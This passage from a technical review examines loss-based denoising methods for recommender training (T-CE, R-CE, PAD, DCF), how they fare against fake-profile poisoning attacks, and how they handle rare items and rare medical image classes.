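If 5% of interactions are fake and a 20% drop rate removes only genuine ones, the fake share rises to 6.25% (5 of every 80 remaining interactions). The table shows how this share depends on what the filter removes at the same drop rate.

| Fake interactions dropped | Fake share of what remains |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25% |
| 20%, as with random dropping | 5% |
| 50% | 3.1% |
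| All | 0% |

The fake share rises whenever q is smaller than ε, that is, when the filter drops fewer fakes than random dropping would. At the drop rates that worked best for GMF (10% to 30%), a filter that catches no fakes raises the share from 5% to between 5.6% and 7.1%.

R-CE has a milder version of the problem. Suppose the model scores the fake interactions at 0.9 and the genuine ones at 0.5. At β = 0.2 their weights are 0.98 and 0.87, so the fake interactions' share of the total weight rises from 5% to 5.6%.

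These shares overstate how much the fake interactions affect the model at any one step, because an interaction that already fits well barely changes the parameters. By then, however, the model has learned what the attacker wanted it to learn, and neither T-CE nor R-CE undoes that.

### Closely fitted users and a denoiser that backfired

In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang and colleagues trained LightGCN on poisoned data from Gowalla, a location-sharing app, and grouped the real users, rather than the fake accounts, by loss. Users with smaller losses were more likely to have at least one target item in their top 50 recommendations.

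They explain that an attack works through chains in the data, in which a real user shares an item with a fake account that links to the target. A model that fits a user closely is more likely to pick up the whole chain. In one example, the cosine similarity between a user's vector and the target's (which compares their directions, not their lengths) was 0.76 for a closely fitted user and 0.53 for a poorly fitted one.

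Zhang and colleagues checked every 30 passes during 300 passes of training, and almost no user had a target item in the top 50 at all ten checks. Most users who had one there at some point moved in and out of this affected group more than once.

Their defence, vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT), follows from this. Adversarial training shifts the user and item vectors slightly in the direction that harms the ranking most, and trains the model to rank well despite the shift. VAT makes the shifts larger for users with small losses, treating a close fit as a sign of danger. A follow-up by Long, Chen and Chen (2026), *Robust Recommendation Adversarial Training Based on Self-Purification Data Sanitization*, also replaces suspicious interactions of high-risk users with labels that the model predicts confidently. That could backfire if the model has already learned the attack.

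Zhang and colleagues compared VAT with several other defences, including a denoiser that removes interactions whose user and item vectors are dissimilar. The fake accounts numbered 1% of the users and promoted five obscure items. The table shows attack success (T-HR@50) without and with the denoiser. The DP and Rev attacks optimise their fake profiles. The row for matrix factorisation on Yelp uses figures from the group's other 2024 paper, *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, which includes the same comparison.

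| Model and data | Random attack | Bandwagon attack | DP attack | Rev attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN, Yelp | 0.381% → 0.058% | 1.286% → 1.609% | 0.451% → 3.939% | 1.761% → 5.965% |
| LightGCN, Gowalla | 0.234% → 0.118% | 0.639% → 0.334% | 0.231% → 0.585% | 0.718% → 1.304% |
| Matrix factorisation, Yelp | 0.035% → 0.108% | 0.073% → 0.181% | 0.223% → 0.376% | 0.153% → 0.331% |
| Matrix factorisation, Gowalla | 0.148% → 0.200% | 0.120% → 0.165% | 0.201% → 0.292% | 0.246% → 0.355% |

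The denoiser reduced attack success in three of the sixteen cases and increased it in the other thirteen. Some of the increases are within the variation between repeated runs, but those for optimised attacks on LightGCN with the Yelp data are not. The DP attack got each target recommended to about 140 Yelp users without the denoiser and about 1,250 with it. For the Rev attack, the number of users more than tripled, to about 1,890. VAT reduced the success of all four attacks on LightGCN with the Yelp data to between 0.08% and 0.93%.

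The results on a third dataset, of news clicks, were less clear. With matrix factorisation, the denoiser cut the figure for the bandwagon attack from 0.169% to 0.040%, but with LightGCN the figure rose slightly. On clean Yelp data, with no attack, the denoiser lowered matrix factorisation's hit ratio in the top 20 from 3.76% to 3.41%.

A higher share of fake data cannot explain why the attack becomes almost nine times as successful. The denoiser may contribute by removing users' unusual interests and keeping popular items. Real histories would then look more like the fake ones, which often include popular items to look normal. The model may also fit the pruned data more closely, and attacks most often reached closely fitted users. Zhang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

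### How close the denoiser is to T-CE

The similarity denoiser and T-CE both discard the interactions that agree least with what the model has learned so far, so neither removes a poisoned interaction that matches the learned pattern.

*Towards Robust Neural Graph Collaborative Filtering via Structure Denoising and Embedding Perturbation* (2023), one of the two papers behind the denoiser, represents an item by the average vector of the users who interacted with it, and a user by the average vector of people who share items with that user. It scores each interaction by the cosine similarity of the two averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It then removes interactions below a fixed threshold from the graph and weights the others in proportion to their similarity. This combines the cut-off of T-CE with something like the weights of R-CE.

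The users who interacted with an obscure target are fake accounts, and many of the accounts that share items with a fake user are fake too. The averages over these two groups are therefore similar, which makes the fake interaction look clean.

The methods differ in three ways that could change the outcome:

- T-CE ranks interactions by a score that, in matrix factorisation, grows with the length of the vectors as well as their alignment. Popular items tend to have long vectors, so T-CE may favour them more than a cosine measure does.
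- T-CE discards a set share of the positives in each batch, and the share rises during training. The denoiser has a fixed threshold, so the share it discards can vary.
- The denoiser removes an interaction from the graph. T-CE only removes it from the loss, so in LightGCN a dropped interaction still passes messages between its user and its item.

The last difference may explain why the denoiser worked against random attacks on LightGCN. In a random profile, the model fits the fillers badly and the targets well. Removing the fillers from the graph cuts the links between the fake accounts and real users, so the target cannot reach real users through the graph. T-CE would drop the fillers from the loss but leave those links in place.

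Because of these differences, the table can't replace a test of T-CE. *Proactive Dimension-Adaptive Denoising for Graph Collaborative Filtering via Representation Coherence* (2026) groups T-CE and R-CE as methods that evaluate interactions by their loss, and puts methods that prune the graph in a separate family.

No published study appears to have tested T-CE or R-CE directly on injected fake profiles. Researchers on denoising and researchers on attacks mostly work separately. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) covers denoising and defences against poisoning under separate headings. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) tested a new attack against three defences, none of which filters by training loss. The five rival defences in the Trust-GRS study did not include T-CE or R-CE.

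A direct test would take little work, since the code for both losses and for many attacks is public. It would need to report attack success as well as accuracy, count the fake interactions among those that T-CE drops, and include a model that drops the same share of interactions at random. Judging by the Douban experiment and the similarity denoiser, T-CE would probably catch some crude profiles and miss most of the optimised ones.

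### When poison does have a large loss

Suppose a fake account has five targets and 95 fillers picked at random from a catalogue of 10,000 items. About 1% of such accounts share any given filler. At that share, the score formula gives each filler a score of about 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The profile's average loss is then about 0.66, even though its targets fit perfectly. A real user with consistent tastes would usually have a lower loss.

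If an attacker copies a fake profile's filler items from a real user's history, the model fits them about as well as it fits the real user's interactions, and it fits the target items better. The fake profile's average loss is therefore lower than the real user's. Summing the loss over the whole account would detect the profile with random fillers but miss the copied one.

This agrees with tests of denoisers on data with added random interactions. The method in the 2023 structure-denoising paper improved accuracy over the best competing method by up to 8.25% on the original datasets and by up to 19.61% on datasets with injected random noise. The method also perturbs the vectors during training, so not all of the gain comes from denoising.

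Extreme ratings also leave large residuals, which helped trimmed matrix factorisation find many fake accounts on MovieLens. Click data lacks this signal, and even in rating data an attacker can weaken it by giving four stars instead of five, which loses only part of the attack's effect.

The trimming results also fit the shared-profile explanation. When filler lists were short, Hidano and Kiyomoto's method missed far more fake accounts in the bandwagon attack than in the random attack. Popular filler items are easier to predict, so they add less to an account's loss.

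### Attackers who know the filter

Most of the attacks discussed so far were designed without a loss filter in mind. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studies attackers who know the filter and design their attacks to evade it. It covers linear classifiers and five common filters that remove suspicious training points before the final training. One of these filters, which is close to T-CE, trains a model on all the data and discards the points that the model fits worst.

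Koh and colleagues had the attacker look for the most harmful data that would still pass the defender's filters. With the filters in place, adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%. They concluded that poisoned points need not have a high loss under the model trained on them, so a defender cannot rely on discarding the highest-loss points.

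Earlier attacks, which did not take defences into account, still failed against the same filters. Koh and colleagues also gave their attacker the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. An attacker on a shopping site would know much less, although public reviews reveal a good part of the data.

Their distinction between independent and coordinated anomalies also applies to recommenders. Anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, such as stray clicks. But an attacker can place all the poisoned points together, so that each one looks normal beside the others. Fake profiles already cluster this way because they share targets, even when the attacker didn't design them to evade a loss filter.

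The reverse filter, which treats small loss as suspect, would face the same difficulty. Mu and colleagues say they may study attacks that smooth out the differences between fake and real data, which would weaken the signal that Trust-GRS uses. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, have already generated fake profiles that promoted their targets more strongly than earlier attacks did and were harder to detect. Fake profiles that avoid both tails of the loss ranking share less and so reinforce one another less, but nobody seems to have measured how much this weakens the attack.

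### A guarantee that does not depend on fit

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, avoid the question of which interactions look suspicious. Their method limits how much any small group of accounts can influence the recommendations. It works in three steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the users, each with s users.
2. Train a separate recommender on each subset. Any algorithm will do.
3. Recommend to each user the N items that appear most often in the lists the separate recommenders make for that user.

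If there are few fake accounts and the subsets are small, many subsets contain no fakes, and the recommenders trained on them are unaffected. On MovieLens 1M, with 6,040 real users and 60 fake ones, a random subset of 50 users has a 61% chance of containing no fakes, compared with 13% for a subset of 200. Smaller subsets therefore give more protection but leave each recommender with less training data.

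Jia and colleagues proved that, for a given number of fake accounts, PORE keeps at least r of a user's N recommended items the same whatever the fake accounts contain. The number r depends on how often each item appears in the lists that PORE combines, and it differs between users. The proof holds even if each fake account rates as many items as the attacker likes and the attacker knows the whole system. A fake profile gains no advantage from being fitted perfectly, because PORE does not use the loss.

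On MovieLens data without an attack, PORE was about as accurate as an ordinary recommender. Its main drawback is that it has to train many recommenders, because each one can only serve the users in its own subset. With subsets of 50 users on MovieLens 1M, each user belongs to fewer than 1% of the subsets.

The guarantee covers untargeted attacks, which are meant to make recommendations worse in general. A shilling attack is usually meant to get a single item into the list. If eight of a user's ten items are guaranteed not to change, the attacker's item could still take one of the other two places.

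## Genuine interactions that are hard to fit

A planted interaction can have a small loss and still be worthless, while a genuine interaction, which reflects real liking, can have a large loss because the model has little to predict it from. Truncated loss drops these hard genuine interactions and reweighted loss gives them less weight, so the model loses evidence it could have learned from.

Suppose a shopper who has bought phone accessories and a pair of headphones then buys a guitar. *Hard vs. Noise* (Song, Chao and Liu, 2025) uses headphones and a guitar as an example. A language model can infer that someone who buys headphones enjoys music and might want a guitar. If no other headphone buyers have bought guitars, a recommender that knows only who bought what cannot make that connection, so the purchase has a large loss.

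If the same shopper taps on a lawnmower by accident, that interaction also has a large loss, but it is noise. Suppose 200 fake accounts all buy the headphones and one obscure brand of guitar strap. The model soon fits these purchases well, so the poisoned interactions have small losses. A filter based on loss therefore drops or down-weights the guitar along with the lawnmower, but keeps the fake purchases of the guitar strap.

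Song and colleagues tracked losses and predicted scores during training and found that hard and noisy samples overlapped in both. However, the hard samples in their plot are negatives, items the user has not interacted with but that the model has difficulty scoring low. The plot is therefore only indirect evidence about genuine purchases and clicks.

### Why rare items start with larger losses

Many genuine interactions that are hard to fit involve tail items. A rough calculation for the Yelp dataset, which has about 1.34 million training interactions, shows why. With one negative sampled per interaction, evenly over the 57,396 items, each item receives about 23 negatives per pass through the data, regardless of its popularity. If the model has so far learned item popularity but not individual tastes, its best score for an item with n interactions is n/(n + 23).

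| Interactions with the item | Score | Loss | R-CE weight at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 1.72 | 0.71 |
| 23 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

At this stage, all five interactions with the restaurant in the top row have a loss of 1.72, whether the visitors loved it or hated it. Ranking interactions by loss would just rank the restaurants by popularity. As the model learns individual tastes, it will fit some of the five interactions better, but it has only those five examples to learn who likes the restaurant.

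Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in real losses. They trained GMF on Yelp in the ordinary way and compared the losses of genuine interactions, genuine interactions with tail items, and noisy interactions early in training. The losses of the genuine tail interactions overlapped with those of the noisy ones and even exceeded them. Zeng and colleagues present this as a diagnostic example from one model, one dataset and one moment in training.

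Genuine interactions with tail items can have larger losses than noisy interactions, even though *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback* found that noisy interactions had larger losses than genuine ones on average, including on Yelp. Head items supply most interactions, so they dominate the average. If 80% of the genuine interactions have a loss of 0.3 and the other 20%, on tail items, have a loss of 1.5, the average genuine loss is 0.54. Noisy interactions with an average loss of 1.0 would be well above that average, but a filter that drops the largest losses would remove the genuine tail interactions before them.

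### The head-tail signal ratio

To measure what a filter does to the balance between popular and obscure items, Zeng and colleagues define a head-tail signal ratio. They choose a popularity threshold and call the items above it head items and the rest tail items. The ratio is

B = ( w̄_H · P_H ) / ( w̄_T · P_T )

where P_H and P_T are the shares of observed interactions that involve head and tail items, and w̄_H and w̄_T are the average weights that those interactions receive in training. A higher B means that more of the training signal comes from head items. In ordinary training every weight is 1, so B is just P_H/P_T.

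Their proposition says that a loss-based filter raises B above its value in ordinary training if two conditions hold:

- An interaction's weight never increases as its loss increases. This is true of both T-CE and R-CE.
- The distribution of losses for tail items is shifted to the right of the one for head items. For any level of loss, a tail interaction is then at least as likely as a head interaction to exceed it.

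To prove this, we first note that P_H and P_T do not depend on the filter, so the filter multiplies B by w̄_H/w̄_T. We then sort the head losses and the tail losses separately from smallest to largest and match them by percentile. By the second condition, each tail loss is at least as large as its matched head loss, so by the first condition its weight is no larger. Averaging over all pairs gives w̄_T ≤ w̄_H, with strict inequality if the weights differ in a meaningful share of the pairs.

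Suppose we observe 1,000 interactions, 800 with head items and 200 with tail items. Half of the head interactions score 0.9 and half score 0.5. Half of the tail interactions score 0.5 and half score 0.05.

| Training | Total weight, head | Total weight, tail | Ratio B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 200 | 4.0 |
| R-CE, β = 0.2 | 740 | 142 | 5.2 |
| T-CE, drop rate 10% | 800 | 100 | 8.0 |

R-CE raises the ratio by 30%. T-CE doubles it, because the 100 interactions with the largest losses all involve tail items.

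The result depends on the second condition, which a larger average loss for tail items does not guarantee. Suppose every head interaction has a loss of 2, while half of the tail interactions have a loss near 0 and half have a loss of 5. The average tail loss is 2.5, but R-CE at β = 0.2 gives tail interactions an average weight of 0.68 and head interactions 0.67, so the ratio falls slightly. Tail items with a few devoted fans and a few stray visitors might have losses like these. Zeng and colleagues stress that they describe one situation in which filtering favours head items and do not claim that it always does.

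A higher ratio may also be harmless, because B counts both noisy and genuine interactions. If the 100 tail interactions that T-CE dropped in the example were all mis-clicks, a perfect filter would have dropped them too and also doubled the ratio. The harm depends on how many of the dropped tail interactions were genuine.

### Accuracy and coverage

Zeng and colleagues compared ordinary training with six denoising methods, including T-CE and R-CE, on three datasets under the usual protocol. Their version of Amazon-book has only a million interactions, so its figures can't be compared with those from 2020. The table shows Recall@50, with their own method, PAD, in the last column.

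| Model and data | Ordinary | R-CE | T-CE | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMF, MovieLens | 0.1998 | 0.1985 | 0.2065 | 0.2085 |
| GMF, Amazon-book | 0.1222 | 0.1231 | 0.1294 | 0.1369 |
| GMF, Yelp | 0.0857 | 0.0868 | 0.0885 | 0.0971 |
| NeuMF, MovieLens | 0.1974 | 0.1989 | 0.1965 | 0.2081 |
| NeuMF, Amazon-book | 0.1104 | 0.1086 | 0.1192 | 0.1279 |
| NeuMF, Yelp | 0.0728 | 0.0772 | 0.0748 | 0.0802 |
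| LightGCN, MovieLens | 0.1938 | 0.1995 | 0.1961 | 0.2018 |
| LightGCN, Amazon-book | 0.1766 | 0.1394 | 0.1351 | 0.1749 |
| LightGCN, Yelp | 0.1215 | 0.0932 | 0.0989 | 0.1140 |

T-CE raised GMF's recall by 3% to 6% on all three datasets. But with LightGCN on the two larger datasets, both losses reduced recall by 19% to 24%, and the other four denoising methods also did worse than ordinary training. The results don't include the spread over repeated runs, so gains of 1% or 2% mean little. Drops of about a fifth, with all six methods doing worse on both datasets, are much harder to attribute to chance.

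The model again mattered more than the filter. LightGCN with ordinary training beat every version of GMF and NeuMF by a wide margin on Amazon-book and Yelp. A platform that already uses a graph model would have lost accuracy by adding T-CE or R-CE.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that LightGCN needs less denoising because averaging over neighbours smooths out sparse or noisy signals. This would explain why a filter brings no gain, but not why it causes a loss of 20%. If the graph makes tail items easier to fit, a filter should also drop fewer of them. Perhaps LightGCN learns more from its hardest interactions than GMF does, so removing any of them would hurt its performance. The paper compares tail and noisy losses only for GMF, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations.

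They also measured how much of the catalogue the recommendations covered. Coverage@50 counts the distinct items that appear in at least one user's top 50, and Gini-Div reflects how evenly recommendations are spread over items. The denoising methods often scored lower than ordinary training on both, especially later in training, though the size of the drop varied between models and datasets. A drop would be expected if filtering weakened the signal from tail items, but it is not direct proof, since coverage can fall for other reasons.

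Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions, because recall on a random test set mostly measures performance on popular items. If 80% of the test interactions involve popular items, a 5% improvement on those items cancels out a 20% loss on tail items. The main results give only recall over all items, so T-CE with GMF could have lost recall on tail items despite its overall gains.

### The same filters with a pairwise loss

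Ordinary training, T-CE and R-CE all used cross-entropy in those tests. Zeng and colleagues repeated the Yelp comparison with the BPR loss.

| Recall@50 on Yelp, BPR loss | Ordinary | R-CE | T-CE | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | 0.1040 | 0.1017 | 0.0847 | 0.1121 |
| NeuMF | 0.0896 | 0.0995 | 0.0464 | 0.1061 |
| LightGCN | 0.1381 | 0.1314 | 0.0770 | 0.1382 |

Here T-CE lowered recall for all three models, and by almost half for NeuMF and LightGCN. One likely reason is that BPR computes each loss from a pair of items, one the user interacted with and one sampled as a negative. If the user would have liked the sampled negative, the loss can be large, and truncation then discards a genuine interaction.

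Switching from cross-entropy to BPR raised recall more than any of the filters did under cross-entropy. With ordinary training, GMF's recall rose from 0.0857 to 0.1040, while the best denoising method under cross-entropy reached 0.0971. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to denoising could therefore come from compensating for a weak training objective.

### A weight that depends on popularity

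The remedy that Zeng and colleagues propose is popularity-aware denoising, or PAD. It takes the weight w from an existing denoiser and moves it towards 1 for less popular items:

w_PAD(u,i) = (1 − s_i) + s_i · w(u,i)

s_i = ( pop(i) / pop_max )^η

where pop(i) is the number of interactions with item i, pop_max is the number for the most popular item, and η controls how quickly the denoising weakens as popularity falls. For the most popular item s is 1 and the denoiser works at full strength. As s approaches 0, the weight approaches 1, as in ordinary training.

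In the main experiments, w is the R-CE weight with an exponent of 0.2, and η is 0.5. An item with 1% as many interactions as the most popular item then has s = 0.1. If the model scores one of that item's interactions at 0.05, the interaction's weight is 0.55 under R-CE and 0.95 under PAD.

Zeng and colleagues also prove that PAD lowers the head-tail ratio compared with the denoiser it is built on, under the same conditions as before. In the example with 1,000 interactions, if s is 0.8 for head items and 0.1 for tail items, the total weights become 752 and 194. The ratio is then 3.9, compared with 5.2 under R-CE and 4.0 in ordinary training. PAD can shift the balance slightly towards tail items relative to ordinary training because it lowers the weights of badly fitting head interactions and hardly changes the others.

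PAD had the highest Recall@50 for GMF and NeuMF on all three datasets, between 4% and 16% above ordinary training. With LightGCN, it also did best on MovieLens but was 1% below ordinary training on Amazon-book and 6% below on Yelp. It still recovered most of what R-CE had lost there. PAD generally gave higher coverage than the methods that treat all items alike. In tests with GMF on MovieLens, stronger denoising reduced coverage, and raising η restored much of it with a smaller effect on accuracy.

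Surprisingly, PAD raised GMF's recall on Yelp by 13% while R-CE raised it by 1%, even though PAD's weights always lie between those of ordinary training and those of R-CE. The gap would make sense if R-CE helps on popular items and does almost as much harm on obscure ones. PAD's method of selecting the final model may also contribute. Because the validation data is noisy, PAD uses only the 80% of validation interactions with the smallest losses. The paper describes this step as part of PAD's implementation and does not make clear whether the other methods also used it.

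### Are obscure items less reliable or more?

PAD assumes that interactions with tail items are more reliable than interactions with head items. Zeng and colleagues argue that popular items are shown more often, so people click on them because of their position on the page, while someone who finds an obscure item probably wanted it.

However, if every item attracts unwanted clicks at the same rate, the equations for click rates given earlier support filtering tail items more harshly.

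Greater exposure alone does not settle the matter. Suppose that a platform shows an item to a share θ of users, and that those who see it click with probability a if they would like it and b if they would not. With π as the share who would like it, the reliability of a click is

θπa / ( θπa + θ(1 − π)b ) = πa / ( πa + (1 − π)b )

The exposure θ cancels out, so popular items are noisier only if prominence raises unwanted clicks proportionally more than wanted ones, or if popular items appeal to a smaller share of the people who see them. Both are plausible for a headline at the top of a news page and less plausible for a well-known novel. Comparing the share of low ratings among head and tail items would test this directly. Zeng and colleagues offer their account of exposure as an interpretation and do not test it this way.

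### What the tests on inactive users add

Wang and colleagues found that filtering improved GMF in all four of their user activity groups, including the one with the shortest histories, on both Amazon-book and Yelp. The extended 2021 version of the study reports the same pattern.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that filtering harms inactive users. It is weaker evidence about tail items, because an inactive user may have interacted only with popular ones. If someone has reviewed ten restaurants, nine of them famous, the model can predict those nine interactions from thousands of other people, so the filter leaves most of this person's history intact. A very active reviewer who seeks out obscure places could lose far more interactions and still have plenty left.

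The tests by activity also covered only GMF, which improved in the 2026 experiments too. Both sets of results are consistent with a filter that helps most users of a simple model but narrows the range of items the model recommends. T-CE's low precision on Amazon-book is also consistent with this.

### Would a promoted tail item escape?

Treating tail items more gently could also help attackers. This is an inference from PAD's formula and published attacks, because Zeng and colleagues did not test PAD against fake profiles.

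Attackers often have reason to promote obscure items. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) gives the example of an attacker's own new item, and *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) describes the items that attackers want to promote as usually unpopular. The 2021 study also found that its attack raised obscure targets more. It added fake accounts equal to 5% of the real users to MovieLens-100k and trained NeuMF on the combined data. The share of users who saw the target in their top ten rose from zero to 2.06% for films with fewer than six ratings, and from 0.25% to 1.51% for randomly chosen films.

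Suppose an attacker uses 47 fake accounts, about 5% of the users in that dataset, to promote a film with five real ratings, and the most popular film has 580. The promoted film then has 52 interactions and an s of 0.30. A planted interaction with a score of 0.05 has a weight of 0.55 under R-CE and 0.86 under PAD. PAD is more lenient, even though the attack raises the film's popularity and so makes its denoising a little stronger.

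Yet a planted interaction may not keep a score of 0.05 for long, since fake profiles that share a target are easy to fit. Once the score reaches 0.9, the weight is 0.98 under R-CE and 0.99 under PAD. PAD would therefore lose little protection against coordinated profiles, because R-CE provides hardly any. The difference would be larger if the underlying denoiser were T-CE. A planted interaction with zero weight under T-CE would get a weight of 0.70 under PAD. This would matter mainly for crude attacks, whose interactions sometimes have large losses.

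Popularity is a poor guide to whether an item is under attack, because some attackers promote items that are already popular. *IndirectAD* (2025) tested its attack on targets at four levels of popularity. With a fake-account ratio of 0.1%, the attack raised the share of users who saw a head item in their top 20 from 0.54% to 0.93%. PAD would apply nearly full denoising to an item near the top of the popularity ranking, but the planted interactions would be hidden among many genuine ones that the model already fits well.

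### Rare classes in medical images

Image classification shows more directly what happens to rare but genuine examples, because researchers can add the errors themselves and then check which examples a filter discards. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten methods for learning from wrong labels across seven medical datasets. One of them, Co-teaching, trains two networks side by side, each on the examples that have the smallest losses under the other.

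In one experiment on 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, about 20% of the training labels were changed, with errors that depended on the image. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled examples of the most common class. It discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes early in training, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. The correctly labelled images in these two classes had larger losses than most of the wrongly labelled images in the whole set.

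When 20% of the labels were wrong, overall accuracy at the end of training was 73.1% with Co-teaching and 80.0% with ordinary training. When half were wrong, it was 65.7% with Co-teaching and 55.4% with ordinary training. Filtering by loss thus helped when there was a lot of noise to remove, but at 20% it did more harm than the noise.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether class imbalance was responsible. They took a set of tissue images with nine classes of similar size and removed images until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. With 20% of labels wrong, Co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class of the balanced set. On the unbalanced set, its overall accuracy was still higher (87.6% against 82.5%), but it did worse on the rare classes. Overall accuracy alone would have hidden this, just as overall recall can hide losses on tail items.

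Their remedy resembles PAD. It adjusts the threshold for accepting an example to the size of its class, so that examples from rare classes no longer have to meet the same standard as those from common ones. Together with two other changes to training, this raised the accuracy of one method, DISC, by 9 to 14 percentage points on three datasets with real labelling errors, and DISC then beat ordinary training on all three. Another method, DivideMix, also improved but stayed behind ordinary training on two of them. Because Ma and colleagues made the three changes together, the results do not show how much the class thresholds contributed.

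A recommender could not copy this by ranking interactions within each item. At a drop rate of 10%, an item with five interactions would lose half an interaction, and ranking only five interactions gives little evidence of which one is noise. Ranking interactions within groups of similarly popular items would avoid this problem. T-CE would then drop the same share of interactions from each group and leave the head-tail ratio unchanged.

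## Estimating reliability from more than one loss value

Ranking interactions within groups of similar popularity, or easing the weights on tail items as PAD does, corrects one known bias in the loss, but the filter still relies on a single loss value from one model at one point in training. That value fluctuates from one epoch (one pass through the training data) to the next and depends on how predictable the user is. It gives no direct evidence of whether the user was satisfied or whether the account is real. To address these weaknesses, researchers have added other signals, which require extra memory, labels, text or computing time.

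### Averaging the loss over time

T-CE looks only at the current loss, so it can drop a genuine interaction because of one bad moment in training. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Double Correction Framework for Denoising Recommendation*, proposed a method called DCF that averages each interaction's losses over its most recent epochs, between one and five in their tests. Before averaging, DCF damps each loss L with the function

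φ(L) = log( 1 + L + L²/2 )

Damping leaves a loss of 0.1 at about 0.10 but shrinks a loss of 5 to 2.92. If an interaction's losses over five epochs are 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 5.0 and 0.4, the plain average is 1.32 and the damped average is 0.90. In tests with GMF, removing the damping lowered recall and NDCG by only 0.0003 to 0.0005.

Averaging does not help a hard genuine interaction, because its loss stays large for many epochs. DCF therefore subtracts an allowance from the damped average μ and drops the interactions for which the result is largest:

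L* = μ − σ² · ( i + σ² · log(2i) / i² ) / ( d − σ² )

Here i is the epoch number, d is the number of times the filter has kept the interaction so far, and σ² is a hyperparameter. He and colleagues present L* as the lower bound of a confidence interval. They reason that the losses of hard samples vary more than those of noisy ones, an observation from a 2020 study of negative sampling.

However, σ² is a single constant, tuned over values from 0 to 0.1, rather than the measured variance of each interaction's losses. Within an epoch, two interactions can therefore get different allowances only if the filter has kept them a different number of times. The logarithmic term is tiny, so the allowance is roughly σ² · i / d. With σ² at 0.1, an interaction that the filter has kept in all of the first 20 epochs gets an allowance of 0.10, and one kept in five of them gets 0.41. If the filter has not kept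 the second one again by epoch 50, that interaction's allowance has grown to 1.02.

DCF can return interactions to training after the filter has dropped them repeatedly. This addresses a problem with T-CE, whose dropped interactions tend to stay dropped. To check whether DCF recovers the right interactions, He and colleagues added the ones it had recovered to T-CE's training data, and accuracy improved. Adding the same number of randomly chosen dropped interactions reduced accuracy.

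DCF also relabels the small share of samples with the largest L*, and this share grows during training. A relabelled click counts as a negative from then on, so the model learns to score the item low for that user. This helps if the click was a mistake, but it treats a hard genuine interaction worse than T-CE, which only ignores it. As the relabelled share increased, accuracy first rose and then declined.

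He et al. compared DCF with ordinary training and T-CE on Adressa, MovieLens and Yelp, using four models and averaging over five runs. DCF beat ordinary training in 47 of 48 comparisons and T-CE in 46. The margins were often small. On Yelp, Recall@20 for GMF was 0.0431 with ordinary training, 0.0447 with T-CE and 0.0458 with DCF. For LightGCN, the three figures were 0.0514, 0.0516 and 0.0523.

The contribution of each part of DCF is less clear because the reported results differ. For GMF on MovieLens, the full method's Recall@5 is 0.0427 in the main results, 14% above T-CE, but 0.0471 in the breakdown by component, 26% above T-CE. In that breakdown, each component on its own reaches at least 0.0430. DCF adds little overhead. It has no extra parameters, stores a few past losses per interaction, and spends most of its extra time on sorting, as T-CE does.

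### Keep the uncertain interactions or remove them?

Tran, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat uncertainty in the opposite way. In *Efficient Content-based Recommendation Model Training via Noise-aware Coreset Selection*, they aimed to train a recommender on a coreset, a small stand-in for the full dataset, with about 1% of the data. Their recommenders predict clicks from features such as a user's occupation or a product's category, so they depend less on the history of any single user or item.

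After choosing a coreset, they compute the loss of every record in it ten times, each time with dropout switching off different random parts of the network. They then calculate

L_upper = m + 1.96 · √( v / 10 )

where m is the mean of the ten losses and v is their variance. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the mean. The method removes the 10% of records with the highest L_upper.

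To see how the two rules conflict, take two interactions with ten loss readings each and use the same kind of interval for both. (This simplifies DCF, which uses at most five epochs and a constant instead of a measured variance.)

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Interaction B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

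Interaction A has a steady, mediocre fit, while B fits well at some times and badly at others. This variation makes B's reliability less certain, so B has a smaller lower bound and a larger upper bound than A. A filter that drops the interaction with the larger lower bound therefore drops A, while one that uses the upper bound drops B.

The intervals shrink with more readings, and after about 190 readings of each interaction the conflict disappears, with both bounds ranking A as worse. The two methods therefore differ only in how they treat interactions with too little evidence.

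Both choices can make sense. In sparse interaction data, a purchase may be one of only five that an item has, so an uncertain one is worth keeping. A coreset is chosen from millions of records, so a doubtful one is easy to replace. The studies also measure different kinds of variation. Variation between epochs can mean that the model is still learning an interaction, whereas variation under dropout means that the prediction depends on a few parts of the network. Neither study compared its bound with the opposite one on the same data.

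Tran and colleagues report that their method kept 93% to 95% of full-data accuracy with 1% of the data. They measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random click above a random non-click, so guessing already gives 0.5. On the advertising dataset Criteo, with a model called DeepFM, a random 1% of the data gave 0.7667, their method gave 0.7706 and the full data gave 0.8082, so random selection also kept 95%. The method's advantage over random selection was larger on Avazu, another click dataset, where the corresponding figures were 0.7145, 0.7383 and 0.7852. They found that the denoising step helped on all three datasets, but it was only one part of the method. The step takes little compute because its ten repeated calculations cover only the coreset. Selecting 1% of the data took three to four minutes, while training on all of it took more than 11.

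### The shape of the loss curve

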